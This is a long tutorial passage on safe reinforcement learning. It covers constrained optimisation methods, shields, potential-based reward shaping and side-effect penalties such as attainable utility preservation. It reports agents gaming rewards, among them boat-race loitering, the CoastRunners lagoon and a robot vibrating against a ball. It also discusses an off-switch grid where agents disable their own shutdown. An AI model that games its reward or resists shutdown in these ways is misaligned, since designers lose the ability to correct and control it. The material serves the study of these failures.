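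The exact penalty looks best here, but the table assumes perfect estimates, and a margin is most useful when estimates are poor. The benchmark results are encouraging but not conclusive. Dey and colleagues report that, over three seeds, P2BPO earned the most reward among methods within the cost limit on seven of eight tasks. Some of these wins were small. On one navigation task P2BPO scored 15 and PPO-Lagrangian scored 14, and on another task the winning reward was −0.2.

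Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four running robots with six seeds. Its average cost was below the limit on all four, and no other method within the limit got a higher reward. PCPO also gives the agent a bonus near the limit for actions that strongly affect the cost. The formula uses the absolute size of the effect, so it rewards raising the cost as much as lowering it, which seems odd.

### Keeping every update near the budget

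Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced alongside their fixed-penalty comparison, has no penalty coefficient to set. It searches for the best policy within the budget, but only among policies close to the current one. This neighbourhood is the trust region. CPO measures closeness by the KL divergence, which grows as the action probabilities change, and caps it at δ. Each update has four steps:

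1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes. Estimate its excess cost and how return and cost change with the network's parameters.
2. Find the change within the trust region that raises the return most while keeping the predicted cost within the budget.
3. If no change in the region can bring the cost within the budget, ignore the reward and reduce the cost as much as possible. This is the recovery step.
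4. Shrink the proposed change until the batch estimates confirm that it satisfies the constraints.

Suppose that on the two-route grid the trust region lets q change by at most 0.1 per update. An agent that starts at q = 0.9 takes recovery steps to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. From there it can reach 0.5, the highest value within the budget, and it stays there. With exact estimates, CPO doesn't overshoot, because it computes a new multiplier at every update instead of adding up past excesses.

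Achiam and colleagues proved that, if the update solves the trust-region problem exactly, the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. The expected cost on the two-route grid can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative there only if ε is below about 0.0007. The practical algorithm also replaces the exact problem with straight-line and quadratic approximations estimated from samples. This helps explain why the survey by Wachi and colleagues credits CPO with no safety guarantee, even though its inventors advertised one.

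In the original experiments, CPO held simulated robots close to the limit, while a multiplier method with the same trust region often corrected too little or too much. To add a margin, Achiam and colleagues also raised the cost of each step by a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This removed almost all of the remaining error. Simple multiplier methods later did better on Safety Gym, so CPO is no longer an obvious first choice.

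### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

All the methods so far limit an average over many episodes. The agent doesn't know how much cost it has already caused in the current one. Sauté RL adds this information:

1. At the start of each episode, set the remaining budget to d and include it in what the agent observes.
2. After every step, subtract the cost of that step.
3. Pay the ordinary reward until the remaining budget falls below zero. From then on, pay a very large negative reward instead.
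4. Train any ordinary algorithm on this modified task.

With a budget of 3, the agent can take a shortcut over three hot tiles and then has to avoid the rest. It can also save its budget for where a shortcut helps most. The method needs no model of the environment, but the agent has to be able to measure the cost as it builds up.

This turns the budget into a limit on every episode, which is a different requirement. On the two-route grid, a fall has a cost of 1, so any budget below 1 rules out the short route and any budget of 1 or more leaves it unpenalised. No budget sets the limit at one fall per hundred episodes. Because training uses a large but finite penalty in practice, the agent may still accept a small enough risk of an accident.

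Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) use a milder version in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*. They subtract λ times an episode's total cost if that cost exceeds the limit, and nothing otherwise. They prove that a large enough λ also brings the average cost within the limit.

Their worked example shows how this can reduce reward. Two routes each earn 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. The agent must choose each route at least 10% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' penalty favours the third route once λ exceeds 1, while an ordinary penalty on all costs needs a λ above 2.5. The lower threshold lets the agent find a safe policy sooner, but both penalties lead to the same policy, which uses the third route 80% of the time and earns 4 on average. If the limit applies to the average cost instead, the agent needs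 to use the third route only half the time and can earn 5.5 on average.

### Aiming for zero violations without a model

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive budget makes little sense when any violation is a catastrophe. But under CPO with a budget of zero, an agent that still causes some harm spends much of its training in recovery steps, which ignore reward.

A two-step task illustrates this. One action in the first state leads to a second state, where the agent can earn a reward safely or incur a cost. The best policy takes that action and then acts safely. CPO reduces the cost faster by avoiding the second state altogether, so it never learns to visit that state more often and ends up with a safe policy that earns less than it could.

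SB-TRPO demands only part of the possible safety improvement at each update, which leaves room to improve the reward:

1. Compute the step within the trust region that would reduce the cost most, and the one that would raise the return most.
2. Set the required cost reduction to a fraction β of the largest possible one. Wagner and colleagues use β = 0.75.
3. Mix the two steps, with just enough weight on the cost-reducing one to meet this requirement.
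4. Shrink the result if the batch estimates show that it moves the policy too far or raises the cost.

For example, suppose the cost-reducing step lowers the cost by 0.4 and the return-raising step increases it by 0.2. The update has to lower the cost by 0.3, so it gives the cost-reducing step a weight of about 83%.

Wagner and colleagues proved that the exact version of this update converges to the highest return among zero-cost policies, as long as a zero-cost policy exists and the problem has finitely many states and actions. For the practical version, assuming exact gradients, they proved that a small enough step reduces the cost, and that it doesn't lower the return if the cost-reducing step doesn't work against the reward. Neither result covers harm during training, which they assume takes place in a simulator.

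Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with five seeds and a budget of zero. SB-TRPO completed 66% to 100% of episodes without a violation, depending on the task. On the hardest task, in which a car drives to goals among hazards, it violated the limit in about a third of episodes. CPO violated it in 18%, but its average reward was negative. SB-TRPO offered a better compromise between reward and safety than most of the other methods, but it did not meet the budget of zero on this task. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

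### Shields and action filters

A shield is a separate program that checks every action the agent proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. An action filter does the same for continuous actions such as steering angles, usually by making the smallest correction that restores safety. Both can protect the agent from the start of training, since they don't depend on what it has learned. Wagner and colleagues note that shields typically need an accurate model of the system and can take a lot of computation to run.

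On the two-route grid, a shield enforcing a budget of zero would block the step that carries the 2% risk, so the agent would never fall, even while its policy was still random. But the designer has to know about the risk in advance, and a shield built on a map without random slips would not block that step.

Checking one step ahead isn't enough for a machine with momentum, such as a car that is already going too fast for the next bend. The filter has to allow only actions that leave a safe way to continue. Yun and colleagues do this in their method, PS2-RL, with a backup policy:

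1. The designer defines the safe states and finds a small region around a steady state where a simple controller provably keeps the system forever.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a backup policy to reach this region quickly without leaving the safe states.
3. At each control step, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state for a set time. If it reaches the region safely, the current state is recoverable.
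4. A second policy, trained for the task itself, proposes an action. The filter replaces it with the closest action that keeps the system recoverable.

The backup policy does not need its own proof. If it is poor, fewer states are recoverable and the controller becomes more cautious, but the guarantee still holds for the states that are recoverable. A longer simulation makes more states recoverable but adds more constraints to check. The task policy trains with the filter in place, so it learns to work within the filter's corrections.

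The guarantee covers every step of every run that starts from a recoverable state, and it accounts for the motors' limits. It assumes that the designer knows the system's equations of motion and that they involve no randomness. In practice, the filter checks the simulated path at a finite number of points, so the guarantee also depends on smooth dynamics and fast enough control.

Yun and colleagues' winding-path test, described earlier, shows how much this knowledge helps. The test compared PS2-RL with agents trained using penalty coefficients of 1 and 1,000. PS2-RL was as safe as the agent trained with 1,000 but had about half the sideways error. The largest system they tested was a drone with ten state variables, so we don't yet know how well the method works on larger systems.

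### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the requirement concerns an average, each episode or every step, and on how much the designer knows about the system.

| Requirement | What the designer needs | Method | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost within a positive budget | Cost measurements from many episodes | Multiplier, or exact penalty (P3O) | The optimal policy, if the coefficient is large enough; not training |
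| The same, with a margin below the limit | The same, plus time to tune the margin | IP3O, P2BPO or PCPO | How close the ideal solution is to the best return; not the trained network |
| The same, with small excesses during training | The same, plus a starting policy within the budget | CPO | Each exact update, but with a very loose bound |
| Total cost within a budget in every episode | A running count of the cost | Sauté RL | The optimal policy, as the penalty grows without limit |
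| No violations, dynamics unknown | A simulator where violations do no damage | SB-TRPO, plus a safeguard at deployment | Convergence of the exact update in finite problems |
| No violations, dynamics known, including any random slips | A model of every risky action | Shield | Every step, including training, if the model is right |
| No violations on a machine with momentum | Exact equations without randomness, and a small region with a proven controller | PS2-RL | Every step from a recoverable state, if the equations are right |

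## Shaping the reward without changing the task

A penalty or a budget determines which policy is best, but finding that policy can be slow even on a small grid. Suppose the long route of the two-route grid is a closed corridor, and an untrained agent picks one of four directions at random at each step. Half of its moves run into the side walls, and it needs 180 steps on average to reach the goal nine steps away. With a limit of 100 steps, about 64% of its episodes end before it gets there, and in those it loses a point at every step whatever it does. The agent learns even less about the lava, because it falls in only about once in every 50 trips along the short route. Leike and colleagues found their grids harder to train on than they look, since random moves explore a grid inefficiently, and both of their agents needed a fair amount of tuning just to earn the visible reward.

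Reward shaping adds an extra reward, F, to each step so that the agent learns sooner whether it is doing well, but careless shaping changes the task. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

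### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the standard remedy in 1999, and Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a compact account of it. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses that gain if it returns. In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of steps left to the goal, with γ = 1. A step forward now earns −1 + 1 = 0 and a step back earns −1 − 1 = −2, so the two moves give different rewards from the first step.

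To see why this leaves the best policy alone, add up the shaping rewards over an episode of three steps:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. For an episode of N steps, the total is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because the starting state is set before it acts. If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy, so their order stays the same.

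The same holds for single decisions. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. Klassen points out that this is true for the values under any policy, not just the optimal one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is equally close to optimal without it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

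Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates include the potential. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start by approximating the value function, and a rough approximation is enough. For a grid where 80% of moves go as intended, Ng, Harada and Russell set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, because an attempted step towards the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress.

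Potential-based shaping may not speed up learning much on a real robot. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. The potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale, though, which makes them easier to tune.

### The potential where an episode ends

The proof requires Φ(s_N) = 0, a condition that is easy to miss. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with shaping it compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ and chooses the first whenever γ is above about 0.1.

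On the two-route grid, a designer might give the lava a potential of −1,000 to discourage the agent from entering it. If the goal has a potential of zero and there is no discounting, the agent loses 1,000 points with each fall and never gets them back. This is equivalent to a fixed penalty of 1,000, and any lava potential below −152 switches the agent to the long route. The designer may have wanted that, but it is no longer shaping, and the same reasoning about the size of a penalty applies.

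The potential has to be zero in the state where an episode ends. If only the last shaping reward is set to zero, the total still depends on the potential of the state just before the end. Grześ shows that the potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, though the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The exception in practice is that some training code treats a time limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed. That estimate already accounts for the potential, so the state should then keep its usual potential.

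### The boat race

The boat race in AI Safety Gridworlds is a good exercise in spotting shaping that isn't potential-based. The track is a ring of eight tiles around a wall. The four corner tiles are plain, and the four between them each have an arrow pointing clockwise. In Leike and colleagues' code, every step subtracts 1 point, and entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow earns 3.

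A full lap takes eight steps and enters four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or 0.5 per step. An agent can also step from a corner onto an arrow, which earns 3 − 1 = 2, and step back, which earns −1, so it also averages 0.5 per step. Both behaviours produce the same sequence of rewards, +2, −1, +2, −1, so their discounted returns are also equal. Over a 100-step episode both earn 50 visible points, but the hidden performance function gives 100 to the agent that completes laps and 0 to the one that goes back and forth.

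Exploiting the loophole thus earns the same reward as completing laps, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer either behaviour. Leike and colleagues' two agents both ended up going back and forth. A likely reason is that this takes only two correct decisions, while a lap takes eight. The grid imitates the video game CoastRunners, in which the score comes from hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared and repeatedly catching fire.

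Leike and colleagues remark that the arrow reward is not potential-shaped. Repairing it takes some care, because a potential that depends only on the boat's position has the same value after a lap as before it, and so pays nothing for laps either. The state has to include progress. Suppose the designer pays 12 points for each completed lap, the same as four arrows, and sets Φ to 1.5 times the net number of tiles gained since the last completed lap. With γ = 1, the rewards per step are:

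| Behaviour | Arrow reward | Lap reward with potential |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing clockwise | 0.5 on average | 0.5 |
| Back and forth on one arrow | 0.5 on average | −1 |

The potential adds 1.5 to the reward for a step forward and subtracts the same amount for a step back, so stepping back and forth yields only the step penalties. On the last step of a lap, the potential drops from 10.5 to 0, but the 12-point lap reward more than offsets this. The lap reward defines the task, and the potential only spreads that reward over the eight steps.

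The arrow tiles failed because they rewarded a means as if it were the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even slightly confusing the two can lead to very poor behaviour when the rewarding states are hard to revisit and the useful intermediate ones are easy to revisit. The two-route grid meets both conditions. Reaching the goal ends the episode, while the agent can stay in the cell next to the goal, which has a value of 49, by walking into a wall. Suppose the designer adds a bonus for every step spent in that cell. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, a bonus above 1.49, or 3% of the cell's value, makes staying there forever better than finishing.

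### Warning penalties

A designer who worries about rare falls may penalise the agent just for standing beside the lava. The agent then gets a signal on every trip along the short route instead of one trip in 50. Suppose the cells that the short route reaches after its second, third and fourth steps border the lava, and each visit carries a penalty of w points. The agent makes 2.98 such visits per trip on average, since 2% of trips end at the third step. The long route becomes better once w exceeds 3.04 / 2.98, or about 1.02. A penalty of just over 1 point per visit therefore has the same effect on the choice of route as a penalty of 152 points per fall, and the agent learns about it far sooner.

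The warning penalty measures closeness to the hazard rather than danger. If a railing makes the short route safe, that route earns 45 points and the agent should take it. But with a penalty above 4/3 points per cell, the agent still takes the long route and loses 4 points without being any safer. Only a penalty between 1.02 and 1.33 leads the agent to the right route both with and without the railing, and such a value would be hard to find by guessing.

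Sometimes the designer wants the penalty to change the task. In the lava world, the middle row earns 2 points less than the quickest training route but stays safe when the lava moves. The quickest route passes through three cells directly below the lava, so a warning penalty of 1 point per cell makes the middle row the best route. Such a penalty is a safety margin, and the designer should state and defend it as one.

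A potential built from the distance to lava behaves quite differently. Let Φ be the number of cells to the nearest lava, with zero at the goal as the theorem requires. If the start is three cells away, the shaping rewards add up to −3 on every trip, whether the agent takes the short route, takes the long one or falls in:

short route: 44.04 − 3 = 41.04

long route: 41 − 3 = 38

The short route still scores 3.04 higher. The agent loses a point whenever it moves closer to the lava and, until the episode ends, gains one whenever it moves away, which may make an untrained agent more careful. A similar potential could use the distance signal on the island grid, but it couldn't remove the early incentive to drown there, because it adds the same total to an episode that ends in the water as to one spent wandering.

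Potential-based shaping cannot make an unsafe optimum safe. If the risky route was best before shaping, it is still best afterwards. The threshold for a fixed penalty stays at 152. The best policy under a budget doesn't change either, because shaping the reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change its cost. The designer first has to get the task right with a cost, then add a potential if learning is too slow.

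Besides potential-based shaping, gradually raising the constraint weights can help an agent learn from a complicated reward. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), which studies rewards for robots, cites 2022 work by Leyendecker and colleagues, whose agents were very sensitive to the weight of each constraint and got stuck when they trained on the full reward at once. Raising the weights gradually as the agent succeeded at the task solved this. The safety drawback is that the agent practises with weak constraints first, so this method belongs in a simulator.

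### Shaping the cost

A designer can shape the cost signal instead of the reward. If the extra cost has the potential-based form, every policy's expected cost changes by −Φ(s₀), so the designer has to change the budget by the same amount. Otherwise the limit will be looser or tighter than intended, and the code that checks the budget will not detect the error.

In constrained policy optimisation, Achiam and colleagues used another kind of cost shaping, adding a learned risk estimate to the cost. The addition is never negative, so the agent doesn't get it back by moving away. It is a warning penalty on the cost side that deliberately tightens the constraint. Suppose that on the two-route grid the estimate adds 0.02 at each of the two steps before the danger. The expected cost of a trip along the short route then rises from 0.02 to 0.06. With a budget of 0.01, the agent may take that route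 one time in six instead of one in two, its true risk is 0.33%, and its expected return falls from 42.52 to 41.51.

The paper's ablation compared training with and without the addition, judging both by the original cost. The addition helped, but the agents came close to satisfying the constraint even without it. Adding it also turns a rare signal into a frequent one, which is probably as useful as the margin. The paper's main learning curves mostly plot the enlarged cost, because that is what the algorithm constrains.

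Cost shaping can go badly wrong, as Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) show in *RECREG*. They trained agents on a 15 × 15 slippery grid with a safety rule that spans several steps, and used a monitor with 22 internal states to track it. They tried two potentials on the monitor's states. One gives higher values to states closer to a violation, so approaching a violation costs more. The other uses the number of transitions needed to return to the monitor's initial state.

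With the potential based on closeness to violation, a Q-learning agent with a fixed penalty coefficient of 10 failed to train properly, settling on the safest policy and earning no reward. With the potential based on the way back, both safety and reward improved. Goodall and Belardinelli's own method, which trains a separate backup policy to take over when an action looks too risky, showed smaller effects in the same directions.

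In theory, neither potential should have changed the best policy. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the discrepancy to the delicate balance between reward and penalty, which is surely part of the explanation. But the better-performing potential is also infinite at a violation, where the theorem requires it to be zero, so it isn't pure shaping. Some of its benefit may come from acting as a larger penalty.

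### Progress rewards in Safety Gymnasium

Many readers will first meet shaping in Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, where the navigation tasks reward the robot for progress at every step. Safety-Gymnasium's *Race* page gives the formula as (D_last − D_now)β, where D is the distance to the goal and β is a scale. Without discounting, this is potential-based with Φ = −βD. A robot that drives in a circle earns no net reward, and one that ends farther from the goal than it started has a negative total.

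On a task where a simple robot drives to goals among hazards, Wagner and colleagues report that CPO completed 86% of episodes without a violation but had an average reward of −1.5. The negative reward means that the robot had, on balance, moved away from the goals, which is an easy way to avoid violations.

The formula has no γ in it, so an agent that discounts with γ = 0.99 in effect receives an extra penalty of 0.01βD at every step for being far from the goal. The effect is usually small, but the guarantee no longer holds exactly. The distance can also be misleading. On the harder level of the Race task, the robot can't find the best path from the reward alone and has to use its camera.

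### Checks that reveal bad shaping

The quickest way to check the shaping reward, which needs no training, is to run a few hundred random episodes, add up the discounted shaping reward in each, and compare each total with −Φ(s₀). The two should agree to within rounding error. A mismatch usually means that the potential is non-zero at the end of an episode or that a γ is missing.

A shaping reward that isn't derived from a potential function may let the agent collect reward by repeating a loop. On a small grid, a computer can search for any closed path whose total reward, including step penalties, is positive. The boat race fails this test because a two-step loop earns a net +1. On a larger system, the designer can't enumerate loops and has to check whether the trained agent loiters. Signs of loitering are episodes that run to the time limit, or a few states that account for most of the visits.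 Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a football robot with a bonus for getting the ball, which "vibrates" against the ball to touch it repeatedly and never tries to score.

During training, the designer should plot the shaped return, the original return, the cost, and the share of completed tasks together. The clearest warning that shaping has changed the task is a shaped return that rises while the share of completed tasks stays flat. In the boat race, for example, the shaped return would climb to 50 without the boat finishing a lap.

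As a last test, the designer can double the potential and retrain the agent. The best policy shouldn't change, so if the agent takes a different route, either the shaping has altered the task or training stopped too early. On a grid small enough to solve exactly, the designer can tell which by computing the best policy with and without the shaping reward.

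## Penalising side effects nobody listed

Penalties, budgets and shields all require someone to define harm in advance. That works for lava, but a household robot could break, spill or block thousands of things, and no designer can list them all. Omitting even one object can lead to harm. In the side-effects grid, the reward leaves out the box, so the agent pushes it into a corner to save two steps.

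An impact penalty penalises the agent for any change it makes to the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why changes must be penalised rather than forbidden. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. The reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few steps saved by walking through the vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

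### A baseline and a measure of deviation

At each step the agent receives

r − λ × d(s; s′)

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The designer chooses the baseline and the measure separately. Three baselines are common:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
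- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing for the last step only.

Two of the usual measures depend on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Let R(x; y) be the expected value of γ^N under the best policy for getting from x to y, where N is the number of steps this takes. With γ = 1, R is simply the probability of ever reaching y. The measures are

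unreachability: d = 1 − R(s; s′)

relative reachability: d = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

attainable utility: d = average over a set of goals g of |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|

Unreachability measures only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Relative reachability counts the states the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can. Attainable utility replaces states with goals, and V_g(s) is the most return the agent could earn from s by pursuing goal g. Because of the absolute value, the agent is penalised for becoming more able to achieve a goal, as well as less able.

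### The box in numbers

Suppose a simplified box grid has 24 states, each a combination of positions for the agent and the box. The agent can reach all 24 before it pushes the box, but only 6 once the box is in the corner. With γ = 1, the loss of 18 states gives a relative reachability penalty of 18/24 = 0.75, before weighting by λ. The unsafe route saves two steps, worth 2 points. If the agent receives this penalty once on the unsafe route and never on the detour, λ must exceed 2/0.75, or about 2.67, for the detour to score higher.

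In fact the detour is penalised too. After pushing the box sideways, the agent can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box and can't recreate the starting position. If the sideways push makes 4 of the 24 states unreachable, it adds a penalty of 0.17, and the threshold for λ rises to about 3.43. The unreachability measure fails here at any weight, because the starting position is out of reach after either push and both therefore have the maximum deviation of 1.

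The baseline determines how often the agent is penalised for the same side effect. With the starting-state baseline, a cornered box is penalised at every later step because it still differs from the baseline. If four steps incur the penalty, the total is 3 before weighting, and a weight of 0.67 is enough to make the agent take the detour, provided the detour incurs no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised only once, because by the next step the box is in the corner in the comparison state too.

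### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues built small grids to expose bad incentives. On each grid, they trained a Q-learning agent with every combination of baseline and measure, over 20 seeds. They tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden performance score. The results therefore show whether any of those weights works, but they don't show whether a designer could find it without the hidden score. A scaled score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the undesired one.

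In the sushi grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish, and with the starting-state baseline it is penalised for that loss. Agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish away and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Taking the dish is an example of interference, in which the agent stops events unrelated to its goal.

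The vase grid has the opposite problem. The agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the deviation is 0.2 and λ = 10, so the penalty is 2 points for each step the vase stays intact. An agent that leaves the vase safe for 18 steps loses 36 points and keeps 14. If it collects the reward, puts the vase back and lets it break after three steps, it loses 6 and keeps 44. Undoing the effects of its own success in this way is called offsetting. With a stepwise baseline, the agent would lose 2 points for the rescue and 2 more for putting the vase back, so it does better to leave the vase safe.

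| Baseline | Sushi grid | Vase grid |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | interference with relative reachability and attainable utility | no offsetting |
| Inaction | no interference | offsetting with most measures |
| Stepwise inaction | no interference | no offsetting |

The main exception in the inaction row is a measure with γ = 1 that counts only losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this measure does not penalise it, and the agent has no penalty to offset.

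On the box grid, the score depended on the measure rather than the baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with all three baselines, and unreachability scored 0 with all three.

On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it is also broken in the comparison state, so the agent is never penalised. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate forward from both the actual state and the comparison state, with the agent doing nothing in either simulation, and compare the outcomes.

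### Attainable utility preservation

A broken vase hampers every goal that involves the vase, and spilled paint hampers every goal that needs a clean floor. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, reasoned that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the one its designer meant. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent

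R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)| / Σ Q_i(s, nothing)

Here Q_i(s, a) is the return available for auxiliary goal i after action a. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards, which Turner and colleagues drew at random for each state.

Versions of AUP were tested on five grids, each with a different hazard. The hazards were the box, a pacing human the agent could bump into, the agent's own off-switch, which it could disable, a rescued vase it could return to the belt, and a pallet unrelated to its task that it could block.

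| Agent | Box | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP with stepwise baseline | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP with inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP with stepwise baseline, counting only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
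| Relative reachability with inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

The off-switch column shows why the formula uses an absolute value. Avoiding shutdown makes an agent more able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty only on lost ability doesn't discourage it.

Even the full formula misses this if it is applied only one step ahead. Take an auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now makes 250 points available. Doing nothing now still leaves 249, because the calculation assumes the agent can disable the switch at the next step. The difference is 1, although actual shutdown would lose all 250. The version that passed all five grids had a perfect model of the environment and simulated nine steps of inaction. A version without a model failed the off-switch grid.

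Five random goals were enough to protect the box. This supports the idea that a change which damages one goal tends to damage many, but the test had only one kind of damage to avoid.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, tested the idea more directly. They let an agent act for 10 steps, then gave it a new goal and scored how well it could do on that goal overall. Over 1,000 random goals, the AUP agent beat an ordinary agent 78% of the time on the box grid but only 49% on the grid with the human. They could not explain the difference. When the new goal explicitly penalised the side effect, AUP won by a wide margin on both grids. They call this unsurprising because AUP was designed for those cases.

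### AUP in SafeLife

A SafeLife board has far too many states for a table of random rewards. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* describes a version of AUP with a single auxiliary goal that a network generates:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learns to compress each view of the board into one number. That number becomes the auxiliary reward.
2. A second network spends a million steps learning how much auxiliary reward each action makes available.
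3. PPO trains on the task reward minus the penalty for another 3.9 million steps, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

| Task | Side effects compared with plain PPO | Reward compared with plain PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more fragile ones | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

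These are large reductions for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, but their size is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task with the same settings, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28%. The main comparison also scored agents on the eight boards they had trained on. When every episode used a new board, AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO at every setting tested.

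A cruder penalty, which counts the cells that differ from the starting board, prevented side effects better than AUP on two of the tasks without random growth, but the agent always earned less reward. On tasks where new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered about because, as before, the starting-state baseline penalises it for changes it didn't make.

Two results remain puzzling. Using more auxiliary goals helped on the small grids, but in SafeLife four or eight goals did worse than one. AUP sometimes learned the task faster than PPO, perhaps because the penalty happened to act as reward shaping.

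### When doing nothing is dangerous

The stepwise baseline assumes that doing nothing is a sensible comparison, which isn't true for a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues point out that doing nothing on a winding road leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car is so minor that the agent wouldn't be penalised for it. Wainwright and Eckersley add that letting go of the wheel would count as the least disruptive action.

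*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that the baseline needs to represent only what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalised for events it didn't cause. This works well for the sushi example but poorly for a car the agent is already driving, where inaction causes the crash. An engineer can write a better default, such as following the road, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this takes expert time and isn't always feasible.

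Offsetting, where an agent undoes effects of its own actions, can be desirable. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and forward simulation, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to close the door, but it also encourages an agent that has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt to put it back. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to protect whatever follows from completing the task while letting the agent undo everything else. This requires a known graph and a task with a clear end, so the general problem is still open.

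### Counting states in a large world

Exact relative reachability compares every state with every other. The simplified box grid has 576 ordered pairs, but a world with a billion states has 10^18. Random events add to the difficulty. Wainwright and Eckersley note that an agent in such a world almost never visits the same state twice.

AUP largely answers this objection, since it needs one value estimate per goal and a single goal was enough in SafeLife. The extra compute was modest, at about 8 GPU-hours per run compared with 6 for plain PPO. But AUP still needs an action that does nothing, and a model to catch delayed effects. If the model is bad or the value network is badly trained, AUP will miss side effects and the reward will not show it.

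### Penalties that reward inaction

An agent's safest way to avoid side effects is to do nothing, so a large penalty can stop it from finishing its task. In the 2019 grids, no AUP agent finished its task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty's numerator then equals its denominator, so finishing is worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. Agents with a large λ also stopped moving in SafeLife.

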